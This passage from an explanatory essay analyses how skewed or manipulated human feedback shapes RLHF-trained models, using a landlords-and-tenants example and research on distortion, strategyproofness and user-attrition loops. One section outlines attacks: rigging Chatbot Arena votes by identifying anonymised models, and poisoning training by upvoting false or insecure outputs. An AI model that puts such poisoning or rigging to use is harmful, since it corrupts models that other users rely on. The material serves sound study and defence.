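If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A about 83 times as often as B. If β were 1, it would give A only about 1.6 times as often, matching the original 61 to 39 split. The developer's choice of β can therefore make nearly all the answers follow a modest majority of the suppliers, without any change in the feedback. But if the starting model gave B more than 83 times as often as A, the trained model would still mostly give B.

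With no penalty, the model always gives the preferred answer, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, notes that it most harms groups with little representation in the data. The 2024 paper proposes a different penalty, under which the model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. It recommends this only for questions of opinion, since matching people's choices on a factual question, such as the dose of a medicine, could mean giving a wrong answer some of the time.

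Matching the suppliers' preferences in this way would give the tenants their answer 39% of the time instead of 1%, but they would get it 76% of the time if the comparisons reflected the town. The new penalty removes the amplification but does not correct the skewed supply.

### Correcting the supply with weights

Pollsters correct for a skewed sample by weighting some answers more than others, and a developer could do the same. Each group's weight is its population share divided by its supply share. Each landlord's comparison would count as 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 of a comparison, and each tenant's as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A's share would then fall to 24.2%, and the tenants' answer would win again.

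Weighting has a cost in precision. If the developer has 1,000 comparisons, 200 of them come from tenants, and those 200 now carry 80% of the weight. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The weighted data are about as informative as 308 comparisons from a balanced sample, and the margin of error is 1.8 times as wide as it would be with 1,000 balanced comparisons. Hiring more tenants would be better, but weighting is cheaper, and a developer can do it after collecting the comparisons.

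A more serious weakness is that weighting relies on the tenants who took part being similar to those who did not, and amplifies the effect of any difference. Suppose the developer recruited the participating tenants through a letting agency's newsletter, and most of them get on well with their landlords. If they choose A 45% of the time, then with their comparisons counted four times, the weighted share for A is 50.6% and the landlords' answer wins, even if tenants as a whole would choose A only 12% of the time.

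The developer also has to weight by the right characteristic. Weights for age and nationality would do nothing in this town if landlords and tenants had the same mix of both.

Weighting can even hurt the people it is meant to help. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) uses simulated data to study a related technique for making automated classifiers fairer. The technique increased errors most for small groups in which the outcome being predicted was more common. Overall accuracy did not reveal this, since a small group contributes few cases. Reward models differ from these classifiers, but a developer who weights the data should still check the errors for each group separately.

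### A perfect sample can still give a bad answer

Suppose the developer solves all of these problems and obtains a sample that mirrors the public exactly. On some other question, 70% of people prefer A by one point and 30% prefer B by four. Pooling gives

(0.7 × 73.1%) + (0.3 × 1.8%) = 51.7%

so A wins. But if we count how much each answer matters to people, the average advantage of A is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4) = −0.5 points. The average person would be better off with B.

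A comparison records which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. A person who prefers an answer by one point chooses it 73% of the time, while someone who prefers it by four points chooses it 98% of the time, only a third more often. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should. This helped the landlords somewhat in the first example, where they needed a supply share of 62.2% to win. They would have needed 66.7% if pooling had added up the strength of preferences.

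The 70% have not captured the model, since they supplied no more than their share of the feedback. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences into one decision, call this kind of loss distortion. To tell capture from distortion, a developer could retrain the model with the feedback weighted to match the population. If the tilt disappears, it came from who supplied the feedback, but if it remains, it may be distortion.

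*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons would not reveal which answer has the highest average value, because different populations can produce identical data. To identify that answer, the developer has to know something about who made which comparison.

If the developer can link two comparisons by the same person, it can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for that disagreement. If it knows which group each person belongs to, it can fit a separate reward model for each group and average the scores. In the 70–30 example, the separate models would give leads of +1 and −4, and their weighted average, −0.5, correctly favours B. The same method can correct for a skewed supply of feedback if the developer weights each group by its share of the population. For the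 town this gives (0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 2) = −1.4, whatever share of the comparisons the landlords supplied. Each group must still supply enough comparisons to fit a reliable model.

All these sums treat a score as a measure of how much someone cares. But scores come from how consistently people choose, and a tenant might choose B nearly every time because the difference is obvious rather than because it matters. Nobody can tell which is the reason from comparisons alone, so "average utility" is less precise than its decimal places make it look.

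### Borda voting, and the answers people compare

A pooled reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count. In the usual version, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. An AI answer's equivalent score is the proportion of comparisons it wins against the alternatives in the dataset.

This can favour an answer that hardly anyone strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One likes long summaries much better than short ones, another likes short summaries much better than long, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons against either, so they rank first.

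The winner also depends on which answers the developer puts up for comparison. To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how strongly different groups felt about the options. They then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons, keeping the people and their opinions the same. In 306 cases, about a fifth, some variation changed the Borda ranking, and in 136 it changed the winner. A developer can therefore shift a model's values without changing its annotators, and an investigator who checks only who the annotators were would miss this.

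### How bad can distortion get?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned this problem into a measurement of training methods. They define a method's distortion as

highest average utility any permitted model could achieve / average utility of the model the method produces

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that, for some population, people get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

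Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that they prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of k times the difference in utility. The number k describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. Someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the best 73% of the time when k = 1 and 99.3% of the time when k = 5.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

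(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

In the proof, a small minority love one special answer and get nothing from the others. The majority get nothing from the special answer and very little from any other. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits exactly 50–50, so no method can find the special answer except by luck. For k = 5, the special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much to the average person as any other.

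One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It sets up a game in which two models each propose an answer and the annotators' preferences decide the winner, without giving either answer a score. Training looks for a strategy, usually a mixture of answers, that no rival strategy can beat on average. The rivals include the model that would be best for the public, so the result cannot fall too far behind that model. This guarantee holds however the developer picks the pairs to compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that it also holds under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, provided the comparison is with models that have moved no further.

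For ordinary RLHF, the news is worse. Without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of the Nash limit, and that for large k it is at least about k, twice that limit:

| k | Nash learning: exact distortion | RLHF without a penalty: upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| **5** | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| **10** | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the model can move only a limited distance from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k, and for some ways of choosing pairs it is unbounded. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

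The exponential case looks a lot like capture. Nearly everyone likes answer C best, gets a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority care only about B. Most comparisons set A or B against C. Both usually lose, but the minority prefer B so strongly that it wins slightly more often than A, so the reward model scores B above A. The starting model hardly ever gives C, and the limit stops it from learning to. Training can therefore only shift the model between A and B, and it shifts the model almost entirely to B. Someone who saw only the finished model would find a tiny group getting its way at everyone else's expense, even though that group had supplied no more than its share of the feedback.

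These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that commercial models come close to them. The exponential result relies on people comparing answers that the starting model rarely gives. Developers often have annotators compare the model's own answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad distortion can be in that case.

Nash learning does not remedy capture either. When there are only two answers, it chooses the one that wins more of the comparisons. That is still A in the town, where the landlords supplied most of the comparisons, and it is also A in the 70–30 example.

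### Putting a floor under each group

Average utility can also hide serious harm to a few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to see who gains and who loses, and to limit the losses during training.

They begin by describing each answer with a list of features. A person's preferences are then a list of numbers showing how much they value each feature. The model's impact vector is a third list, showing how far the model shifts the answers people receive compared with choosing at random:

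impact = average over questions of (chance of giving the first answer − ½) × (features of first answer − features of second)

A person's welfare is the inner product of their preferences and the impact vector, meaning you multiply the matching entries and add the results. A welfare of zero means the person does as well as they would with a model that tosses a coin.

In the town, suppose half the questions offer a choice between the landlord's side and the tenant's, and the other half between a brief answer and a long one. The two answers to each question differ by one unit. Landlords value the landlord's side and brevity at 1 each, so their preferences are (1, 1). Tenants' preferences are (−2, 1). A model that always takes the landlord's side and always answers briefly has the impact vector (0.25, 0.25), because each kind of question comes up half the time and the model's answer is half a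 unit from the average of a coin toss.

- Landlords' welfare is (1 × 0.25) + (1 × 0.25) = 0.5.
- Tenants' welfare is (−2 × 0.25) + (1 × 0.25) = −0.25.

A developer who maximised average welfare, but weighted each group by the share of the feedback it supplied, would choose exactly this model. The tenants like its brevity, but would still do better with a coin toss.

This approach makes welfare a simple sum. A model's possible impact vectors form a solid shape with flat sides, and a rule such as "tenants' welfare must not fall below zero" cuts off part of it. Finding the best remaining point is a standard problem called linear programming. In the town, the solution is for the model to keep giving brief answers but side with the landlord in 75% of disputes instead of all of them. Tenants' welfare rises to zero and landlords' falls to 0.375.

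Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor like this is always equivalent to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. Here, it raises the tenants' weight from 0.2 to 0.4, which is still only half their population share of 0.8. At a weight of 0.8, the model would always favor them. A floor of zero therefore protects the tenants from the worst effects of the skewed supply but leaves the landlords with most of their advantage.

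### Tests on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of real choices about who should receive a donated kidney, where a charity should send surplus food, whom to save in trolley problems, and which of two chatbot answers is better. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. The researchers estimated each person's preferences and calculated how various training methods would affect them.

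In the chatbot data, pooled RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would. So did a model that maximised average welfare, so harm to individuals doesn't prove that anyone had too much influence. Setting a floor kept anyone from falling below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from accommodating a small number of people with unusual preferences, which reduced welfare for everyone else.

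Another test followed one participant chosen at random on each question, with equal chances for all, and measured the loss compared with the best possible average. Pooled training comes close to this random choice when everyone supplies an equal share and reliably picks the answer they prefer. (Pooled training is then also strategyproof, a property covered in the section "Suppliers who steer on purpose, and users who leave".) The loss was 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems, and was larger where people disagreed more. Because every participant had the same weight, none of this loss came from a skewed supply of feedback.

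The calculations rely on a short list of features (15 for the chatbot answers) and could miss things people care about. Allowing for more complicated preferences changed little in these data. A model that assumed simpler preferences lost at most 4% of the available welfare.

The more important limitation for capture is that a developer can't protect people without knowing their preferences. All the floors in these tests were for people who had supplied feedback. The same mathematics works for a whole group, using its members' average preferences, but someone has to ask at least some of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that floors and weights give power to whoever sets them. They add that in pooled training the developer already makes such a choice when it decides whom to recruit.

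### Helping the worst-off group

Under population weights, a group that makes up 2% of the public gets 2% of the influence, which may be too little to affect anything. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool of annotators, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people. One reason to want a diverse pool is the view that minorities should have some influence even when their share of the population is too small to give them any.

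MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, first sorts annotators into groups without predefined group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group that the main model currently serves worst and trains the model to raise that group's score.

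In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Pooled training produced text that was positive but long-winded, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. In the tests on the larger model, MaxMin-RLHF won 55% to 60% of comparisons with the untuned model for the minority groups, compared with about 45% under pooling at ten to one. The majority did about as well as before. These cases are easy because one answer can be both positive and short, whereas an answer about the deposit can't side with both the landlord and the tenant.

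When interests do conflict, the method's choice can depend on where each group's zero is set. Reward scores have no natural zero, so adding five points to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. Suppose landlords score A at 1 and B at 0, while tenants score A at 0 and B at 2. Adding five points to both of the tenants' scores makes the landlords look worse off, so the method picks A. Subtracting five instead makes the tenants look worse off, so it picks B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' scores avoid this ambiguity. A developer can also avoid it by fixing a common zero, as Wojtowicz's coin toss does, but choosing that zero requires a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the comparisons.

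MaxMin-RLHF also cannot help people who supplied no feedback, because they never appear among its groups. It does protect people who supplied a small share.

### A different model for each user

If landlords want A and tenants want B, the obvious solution is to give each group what it wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a model trained for the average user suits hardly anyone. An expert and a beginner need different explanations of the same thing, and no average of the two would please both. Developers can adapt a model to each user with fairly little computation, by adding a small set of extra parameters or by including the user's stated preferences in the prompt.

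Personalisation can also reduce distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning so that a model's answers can depend on the user's groups. Their method achieves the same limit on distortion for every group the developer names in advance, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

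A group's share of the feedback still matters, because the method learns about each group from that group's own comparisons. If a group provides 1% of the data, a developer needs 100,000 comparisons in total to get about 1,000 from that group. Brodkey and colleagues also assume that the people giving feedback are a random sample of the people who will use the model, which critics of the current system doubt.

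But personalisation does not help third parties. If a landlord asks a personalised model about the deposit and gets answer A, the landlord gains one point and the tenant loses two. Brodkey and colleagues count only an answer's value to the user who receives it, so their figures would leave out the tenant's loss.

Gârbacea accepts this limit. In her scheme, a model may freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail to each user, and may adapt on sensitive subjects with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety information and anything that could harm third parties must stay the same for everyone. When a landlord's interests conflict with a tenant's, the developer therefore still needs one rule for both and has to decide how much each side's comparisons count.

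## Suppliers who steer on purpose, and users who leave

The landlord and tenant calculations assumed that everyone answers honestly and that the same people supply feedback each time the developer retrains the model. But a supplier who understands the training can misreport to gain influence, and people whom the model serves badly can stop using it, which removes their feedback from the next round. Either way, a group can end up with more influence than its original share of the feedback gave it.

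### How one annotator can outweigh the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who choose their feedback to make the finished model suit them. The developer decides which pairs of answers each annotator sees, but the annotator can respond as if they had different values. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by doing this, whatever the others do.

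Their main example of manipulation relies on a feature that nobody cares about. In a version with invented numbers, answer A scores 10 for accuracy, while answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 10 for formality and 0.1 for mentioning a certain brand. Four annotators value only accuracy, at 1, and a fifth values only the brand mention, also at 1. If they all answer honestly, A is worth 40 in total and B is worth 0.1, so a developer who adds up everyone's values chooses A. But if the fifth annotator pretends to value formality at 5, B appears to be worth 50 and wins, though its real worth is still 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one such annotator can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare under an existing method that adds up values like this.

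MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to help the worst-off group, rewards a different lie. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The method picks A, because its lowest value is 0.5 and B's is 0.375. If the first annotator pretends that A is worth nothing to them, A's lowest reported value falls to 0, so the method picks B and the first annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

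### The price of removing the incentive to lie

Making a method strategyproof can greatly reduce the welfare it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. That is 20% for five annotators and 2.5% for 40, roughly the number who worked on InstructGPT.

The proof treats training as an election in which the possible answers are the candidates and the annotators are the voters. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if voters may rank the candidates in any order and the rule doesn't use chance, a strategyproof rule must either let the same voter always decide or allow only two candidates to ever win.

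Both kinds of rule can pick an answer that is worth little to the group. If one of five annotators always decides, their favourite answer might be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while a second answer is worth 0.99 to them and 1 to each of the others. The rule picks the first answer, for a total value of about 1 when 4.99 was possible. If only two answers can win, both might be nearly worthless to everyone. A later version of the theorem covers rules that use chance, and the limit of 1/k applies to them too.

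These are worst cases, and the theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates. With only two answers, nobody has a reason to lie in an ordinary majority vote.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by making extra assumptions and replacing the average with the median, or middle value. Suppose five annotators value a recommendation to see a lawyer at −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.6 and the median is −1, so on either measure the model should recommend lawyers less. If the last annotator reports 50 instead of 2, the average jumps to 9 and the model starts recommending lawyers, but the median is still −1. That annotator could change the median only by reporting a number below −1, which would lower it when they want it higher.

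The full method has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's values separately, from that person's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which shrinks as the annotator makes more comparisons.
3. Take the median across annotators for each feature. Because of the margins of error, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. Score every model the developer could train by the lowest welfare it would achieve under any of those medians.
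5. Choose the model with the highest score.

If the developer knew the reported values exactly, annotators would never gain by lying. Errors in estimating those values make a gain possible, but it is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. Quadrupling n therefore halves the limit. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of behaviour that a lie might produce in the model, because covering only the best behaviour would leave the estimates too imprecise elsewhere.

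The other guarantee concerns welfare. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of coverage, the shortfall from the best model is at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from estimation errors. Hiring more annotators reduces the first but increases the second. To keep the second term constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

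The assumptions are demanding. The developer must be able to change each feature of the model's behaviour independently, which is often impossible with language because, for instance, an answer that mentions more risks will usually be longer. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median settling near the average as the number of annotators grows, which is reasonable if people's values are spread evenly around the average. But when most people mildly prefer A and a minority strongly prefer B, as in the earlier 70–30 example, the median favours A however many people the developer asks.

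For capture, the biggest weakness is the assumption that the annotators represent the public. The median protects against people who exaggerate but not against over-represented groups. If 80% of the annotators are landlords, the middle annotator is a landlord. A manipulator with several accounts could exploit this too. In the lawyer example, two extra accounts reporting 50 would raise the median from −1 to 1.

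### When annotators can only take sides

Most annotators pick answers without stating how much they value anything, so they can exaggerate by choosing more consistently. An honest landlord in the town picks answer A 73% of the time, and one who wants more influence picks it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when honest choices vary like this, exaggerating one's preferences under pooling always benefits the annotator.

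In the town, exaggeration changes the share of the comparisons that landlords need to supply for their answer to win:

| Who always picks their own side | Supply share landlords need |
|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 62.2% |
| **Landlords only** | 43.2% |
| **Tenants only** | 68.4% |
| **Everyone** | 50% |

If every annotator always picks the answer they prefer, no one has room to exaggerate. An annotator can still switch their vote to the answer they like less, but this can only hurt them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooling is strategyproof in this case, provided people use the model for the same mix of questions as in training. The same is true of any method that settles each question by a vote in which extra support never counts against an answer.

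However, such a vote ignores how strongly people feel. Tenants in the town care twice as much about the deposit as landlords do, but the result in the last row of the table does not reflect this. A strategyproof vote can also still be captured. The proof works for any set of weights, including those of a pool in which landlords supply 80% of the comparisons and have no need to lie.

### Who would organize?

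Few individuals have enough at stake to do any of this. By Olson's logic, the most likely organizers are small groups whose members each have a lot to gain, so letting companies are more likely to organize than tenants. A landlords' association could run a campaign simply by asking its members to press the right feedback buttons. Contractors would find it harder to organize, since many do not know which company they are working for and have promised not to discuss the job.

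AI companies have a motive to influence leaderboard voters, and so do gamblers. Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model on October 31* lists a 2025 bet on which company would lead Chatbot Arena, with 884 traders and $75,000 in trading. That is about $85 per trader, which would not pay for much of a campaign. But people have manipulated betting markets on other subjects. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026) mentions a series of high-profile manipulators on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket.

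Influencing the leaderboard might take few votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. An attacker can recognize an unnamed model by a hidden watermark or with a program trained to identify its style. Voting only for the favoured model is slow, because the site has more than 190 models and the favoured one appears in about 1% of contests. But every contest affects the ratings of other models, so an attacker can also help by voting in contests where the favoured model does not appear. In the simulations, a few hundred votes rigged this way were enough to improve a model's rank.

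*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found leaderboards for image tasks, web design and search similarly fragile. It also lists defences other researchers have proposed, such as making voters log in, limiting how often they vote and looking for suspicious patterns.

Someone could also target the training data directly. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues describe an attack that needs only prompts and the ordinary feedback buttons. Because a model's answers vary, the attacker can prompt it until it gives a false or harmful one, then upvote that answer. In experiments, this taught models invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news, and the changes affected all users. In a commercial product, votes from other users would probably dilute the attack, except on subjects few others ask about.

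Some developers already limit the effect of users' votes for other reasons. The developers of the commercial chatbots described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found users' votes too biased to train on directly. People often gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, which rewarded flattery, and rarely gave one to a useful clarifying question. The developers used predicted votes only as an extra score when ranking possible answers. A campaign would have less influence on a model trained this way.

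Rival campaigns can also weaken each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested groups that altered their data to influence a text classifier. Two groups that each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to about 25% when other groups acted at the same time. This interference helps the public only if the other side can organize too, which Olson's argument makes doubtful for tenants.

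The attacks on AI systems described here show that deliberate steering is possible, but all of them are experiments or simulations. None of these works documents an organized group swaying a commercial model through its feedback. This does not show that such campaigns are rare, because developers seldom publish who supplies their feedback, and a careful campaign would look like ordinary approval.

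### When dissatisfied users leave

The pool of suppliers can also narrow without anyone intending it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recognizer that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Some of those speakers stop using it. The developer then retrains it on data from the remaining users, few of whom have those accents, and it gets worse for the minority who stayed.

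In their model, the size of each group changes from round to round as follows:

next round's users = this round's users × share who stay + newcomers

The share of users who stay falls as the system's errors increase, and the developer trains each new version to minimise the average error. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can turn a fair system into an unfair one. Suppose one group wants the answer +1, another wants −1, and each person's error is the square of the distance between the system's answer and the one they want. If the groups are the same size, the best answer on average is 0, which treats both the same. If the first group grows to 55%, the best answer becomes 0.1. Under one of the rules they consider for how many users stay, 44% of the first group would then stay, but only 30% of the second. Even if equal numbers of newcomers join both groups, the first group's share rises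 to 55.5% in the next round, and eventually the system serves that group alone.

Whether this happens depends on how much one group loses when the system moves towards the other, and how readily users leave. If users are tolerant enough of errors, the system returns to the fair answer after a small disturbance.

The researchers also tested the idea with an autocomplete tool for writing tweets. They trained versions on different mixtures of African-American English and Standard-American English, had 1,000 online workers use them to copy out tweets, and asked whether they would keep using the tool. They used the replies to set how many people left in each round of a simulation, because running the whole process with real users would have cost too much. Since the workers were copying assigned tweets, they may have been more or less patient with the tool than people writing in their own dialect.

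Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst mixture of users within a certain distance of the observed one. Training then ignores cases where the error is already small and gives extra weight to those where it is large. The developer has to estimate how small the smallest group might be, but doesn't need to know who belongs to it. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised the share of workers willing to continue from 70% to 85%, while the share for the other group fell slightly.

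The remedy makes deliberate steering easier. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can produce data that looks like it comes from a badly served minority. Their method gives such data more weight, whereas the median method limits the influence of extreme reports. A developer must therefore decide how to treat unusual feedback without knowing whether it comes from a neglected group or a manipulator.

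### Landlords and tenants over five rounds

The town shows how small differences at the start can grow. In this illustrative case, the developer retrains the model after each round on feedback from the remaining users. The group whose answer wins keeps 95% of its members each round, and the other keeps 80%. Nobody new joins. Landlords need to supply 62.2% of the comparisons to win, so the result depends on which side of that figure they start:

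| Round | Landlords start at 65% | Landlords start at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 65% | 60% |
| **1** | 69% | 56% |
| **2** | 72% | 52% |
| **3** | 76% | 47% |
| **4** | 79% | 43% |
| **5** | 81% | 39% |

A difference of five percentage points has grown to 42. The second column shows landlords moving closer to 20%, their share of the town, but the loop does not stop there. After 11 rounds they would supply less than 20% of the comparisons, and their share would keep falling.

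Fixed rates of leaving are a simplification. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) describes some models of recommender systems that use them and others in which the chance of leaving depends on the quality of the recommendations. The gap between 95% of landlords staying and 80% of tenants staying is also probably too large. In data from Meta AI, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that when the thumbs-up share of a new user's ratings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that even a 50-point gap in approval would go with odds about 1.3 times as high, compared with 4.75 times in the example. If 84% of landlords and 80% of tenants stayed each round, the landlords' share would rise from 65% to only 70% after five rounds.

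Newcomers can stop the loop. Suppose 100 people join each round for every 1,000 in the original pool, and one in five of them is a landlord, as in the town. The landlords' share then falls from 65% to 62.1% after three rounds, and the tenants' answer wins. The landlords would keep their advantage indefinitely only if at least 29% of newcomers were landlords.

### Political sorting between chatbots

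People who leave one chatbot may move to another, and then each chatbot learns from a different public. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) investigated this with language models in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, drawing on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when participants could earn money for accurate answers.

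The researchers then used DPO to train pairs of copies of the same model. In each pair, one copy learned from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mixture, with preferences based on Pew surveys. They tested the copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The paired copies answered between 12% and 41% of the questions differently, depending on the model family. In all 15 pairs, the differences leaned in the expected political direction on average.

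In a smaller test, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each group's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. Disagreement between the copies fell from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. The researchers also simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to their own users. Shuffling the feedback between models removed most of the effect.

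This is good evidence that a sorted audience can change a language model, but weaker evidence that the whole loop operates in the market. The 90–10 split was deliberately extreme, the feedback was simulated, and nobody has tested whether users would choose between the two trained copies because of their political differences.

### What would break the loop

The loop needs dissatisfied people to leave, so it stalls if they can't easily do so. An employee may dislike the chatbot their company chose but keep using it and pressing thumbs-down. Businesses can also find it hard to leave. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use through OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many models, found that early customers often build their systems around the first model that solves their problem, which makes switching difficult. But those who stay keep their influence only if the developer learns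 from them, and businesses' data is often excluded by default.

Good alternatives to a chatbot that favours landlords have mixed effects. Tenants can switch to them, and the developer may fix the chatbot for fear of losing customers. If the developer does not, easy switching makes the pool of people giving the chatbot feedback narrow faster. Tenants who have left may still be harmed by its advice, because their landlords can go on using it.

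A more direct solution is to collect feedback from a fixed panel, whose members keep judging answers whether or not they use the product. When users leave, the people supplying the judgments then stay the same, but the questions the panel sees can still change if the developer takes prompts from current users. For example, a panel of tenants and landlords will have little influence over answers about deposits if only landlords still ask about them.

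## Measuring whose views a model reflects

The fourth premise of the capture argument is that the suppliers' preferences tilt the finished model, despite the other influences on it. Researchers usually look for such a tilt by giving the model opinion-poll questions and working out which groups of people its answers most resemble.

### The opinion-match score

The usual measure comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions and recorded how likely it was to answer A, B, C and so on. This produces percentages like those in a published poll, which they compared with the real percentages for a group of people:

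opinion-match score = average over questions of (1 − distance / (number of options − 1))

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, with each percentage point counted once for every step it moves along the scale. It therefore takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should score better than one that answers "not at all", but many simpler measures would treat the two as equally wrong.

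Suppose a survey asks whether landlords should be free to set rents, with the options agree, unsure and disagree. In one group, 50% agree, 30% are unsure and 20% disagree. The model's percentages are 10, 20 and 70. To turn the group's answers into the model's, you would move 40 points from "agree" to "unsure" and then 50 points from "unsure" to "disagree". The distance is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the score is 1 − 0.9 / 2 = 0.55.

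Other models would get these scores against the same group:

| Model's behaviour | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model above** | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.55 |
| **Always gives the group's most popular answer** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |
| **Picks at random** | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.85 |
| **Copies the group's percentages** | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 |

When a group is closely divided, a model that picks answers at random scores much better than one that always gives the group's most common answer. The score depends on how well the spread of a model's answers matches the group's, and random answers are spread roughly as a divided group's are. A high score can therefore mean that a model has absorbed the group's views or that it has no settled answer.

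### What human feedback did to OpenAI's early models

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group's views were closer to those of the country as a whole than any model's were. On most topics, a typical model agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change.

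The models trained without human feedback most resembled people who had lower incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic faith. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models most resembled people who were liberal, well educated and wealthy. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that this group had much in common with the contractors who trained InstructGPT.

This only loosely resembles what feedback capture would look like from outside. Most of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were not American, while all 60 comparison groups were. Santurkar and colleagues describe an overlap in age, ethnicity and schooling, which doesn't show that the contractors were liberal or rich. The contractors' youth can't fully explain why the tuned models matched people over 65 badly. None of the contractors who replied was that old, but the models that had received no human feedback also matched this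 group badly.

AI21's feedback-tuned model behaved much like the untuned models, so human feedback does not always push a model towards the views of educated liberals. The result may depend on whom a company hires to give feedback or what it tells them to do.

Tuning also made some answers more extreme. One of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Even Democrats are far more divided than that. Strong optimisation can produce this effect even when the feedback is only mildly one-sided, as it did in the town of landlords and tenants. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a more recent comparison of models before and after this kind of training, therefore measures how well they capture the full spread of opinion within a group.

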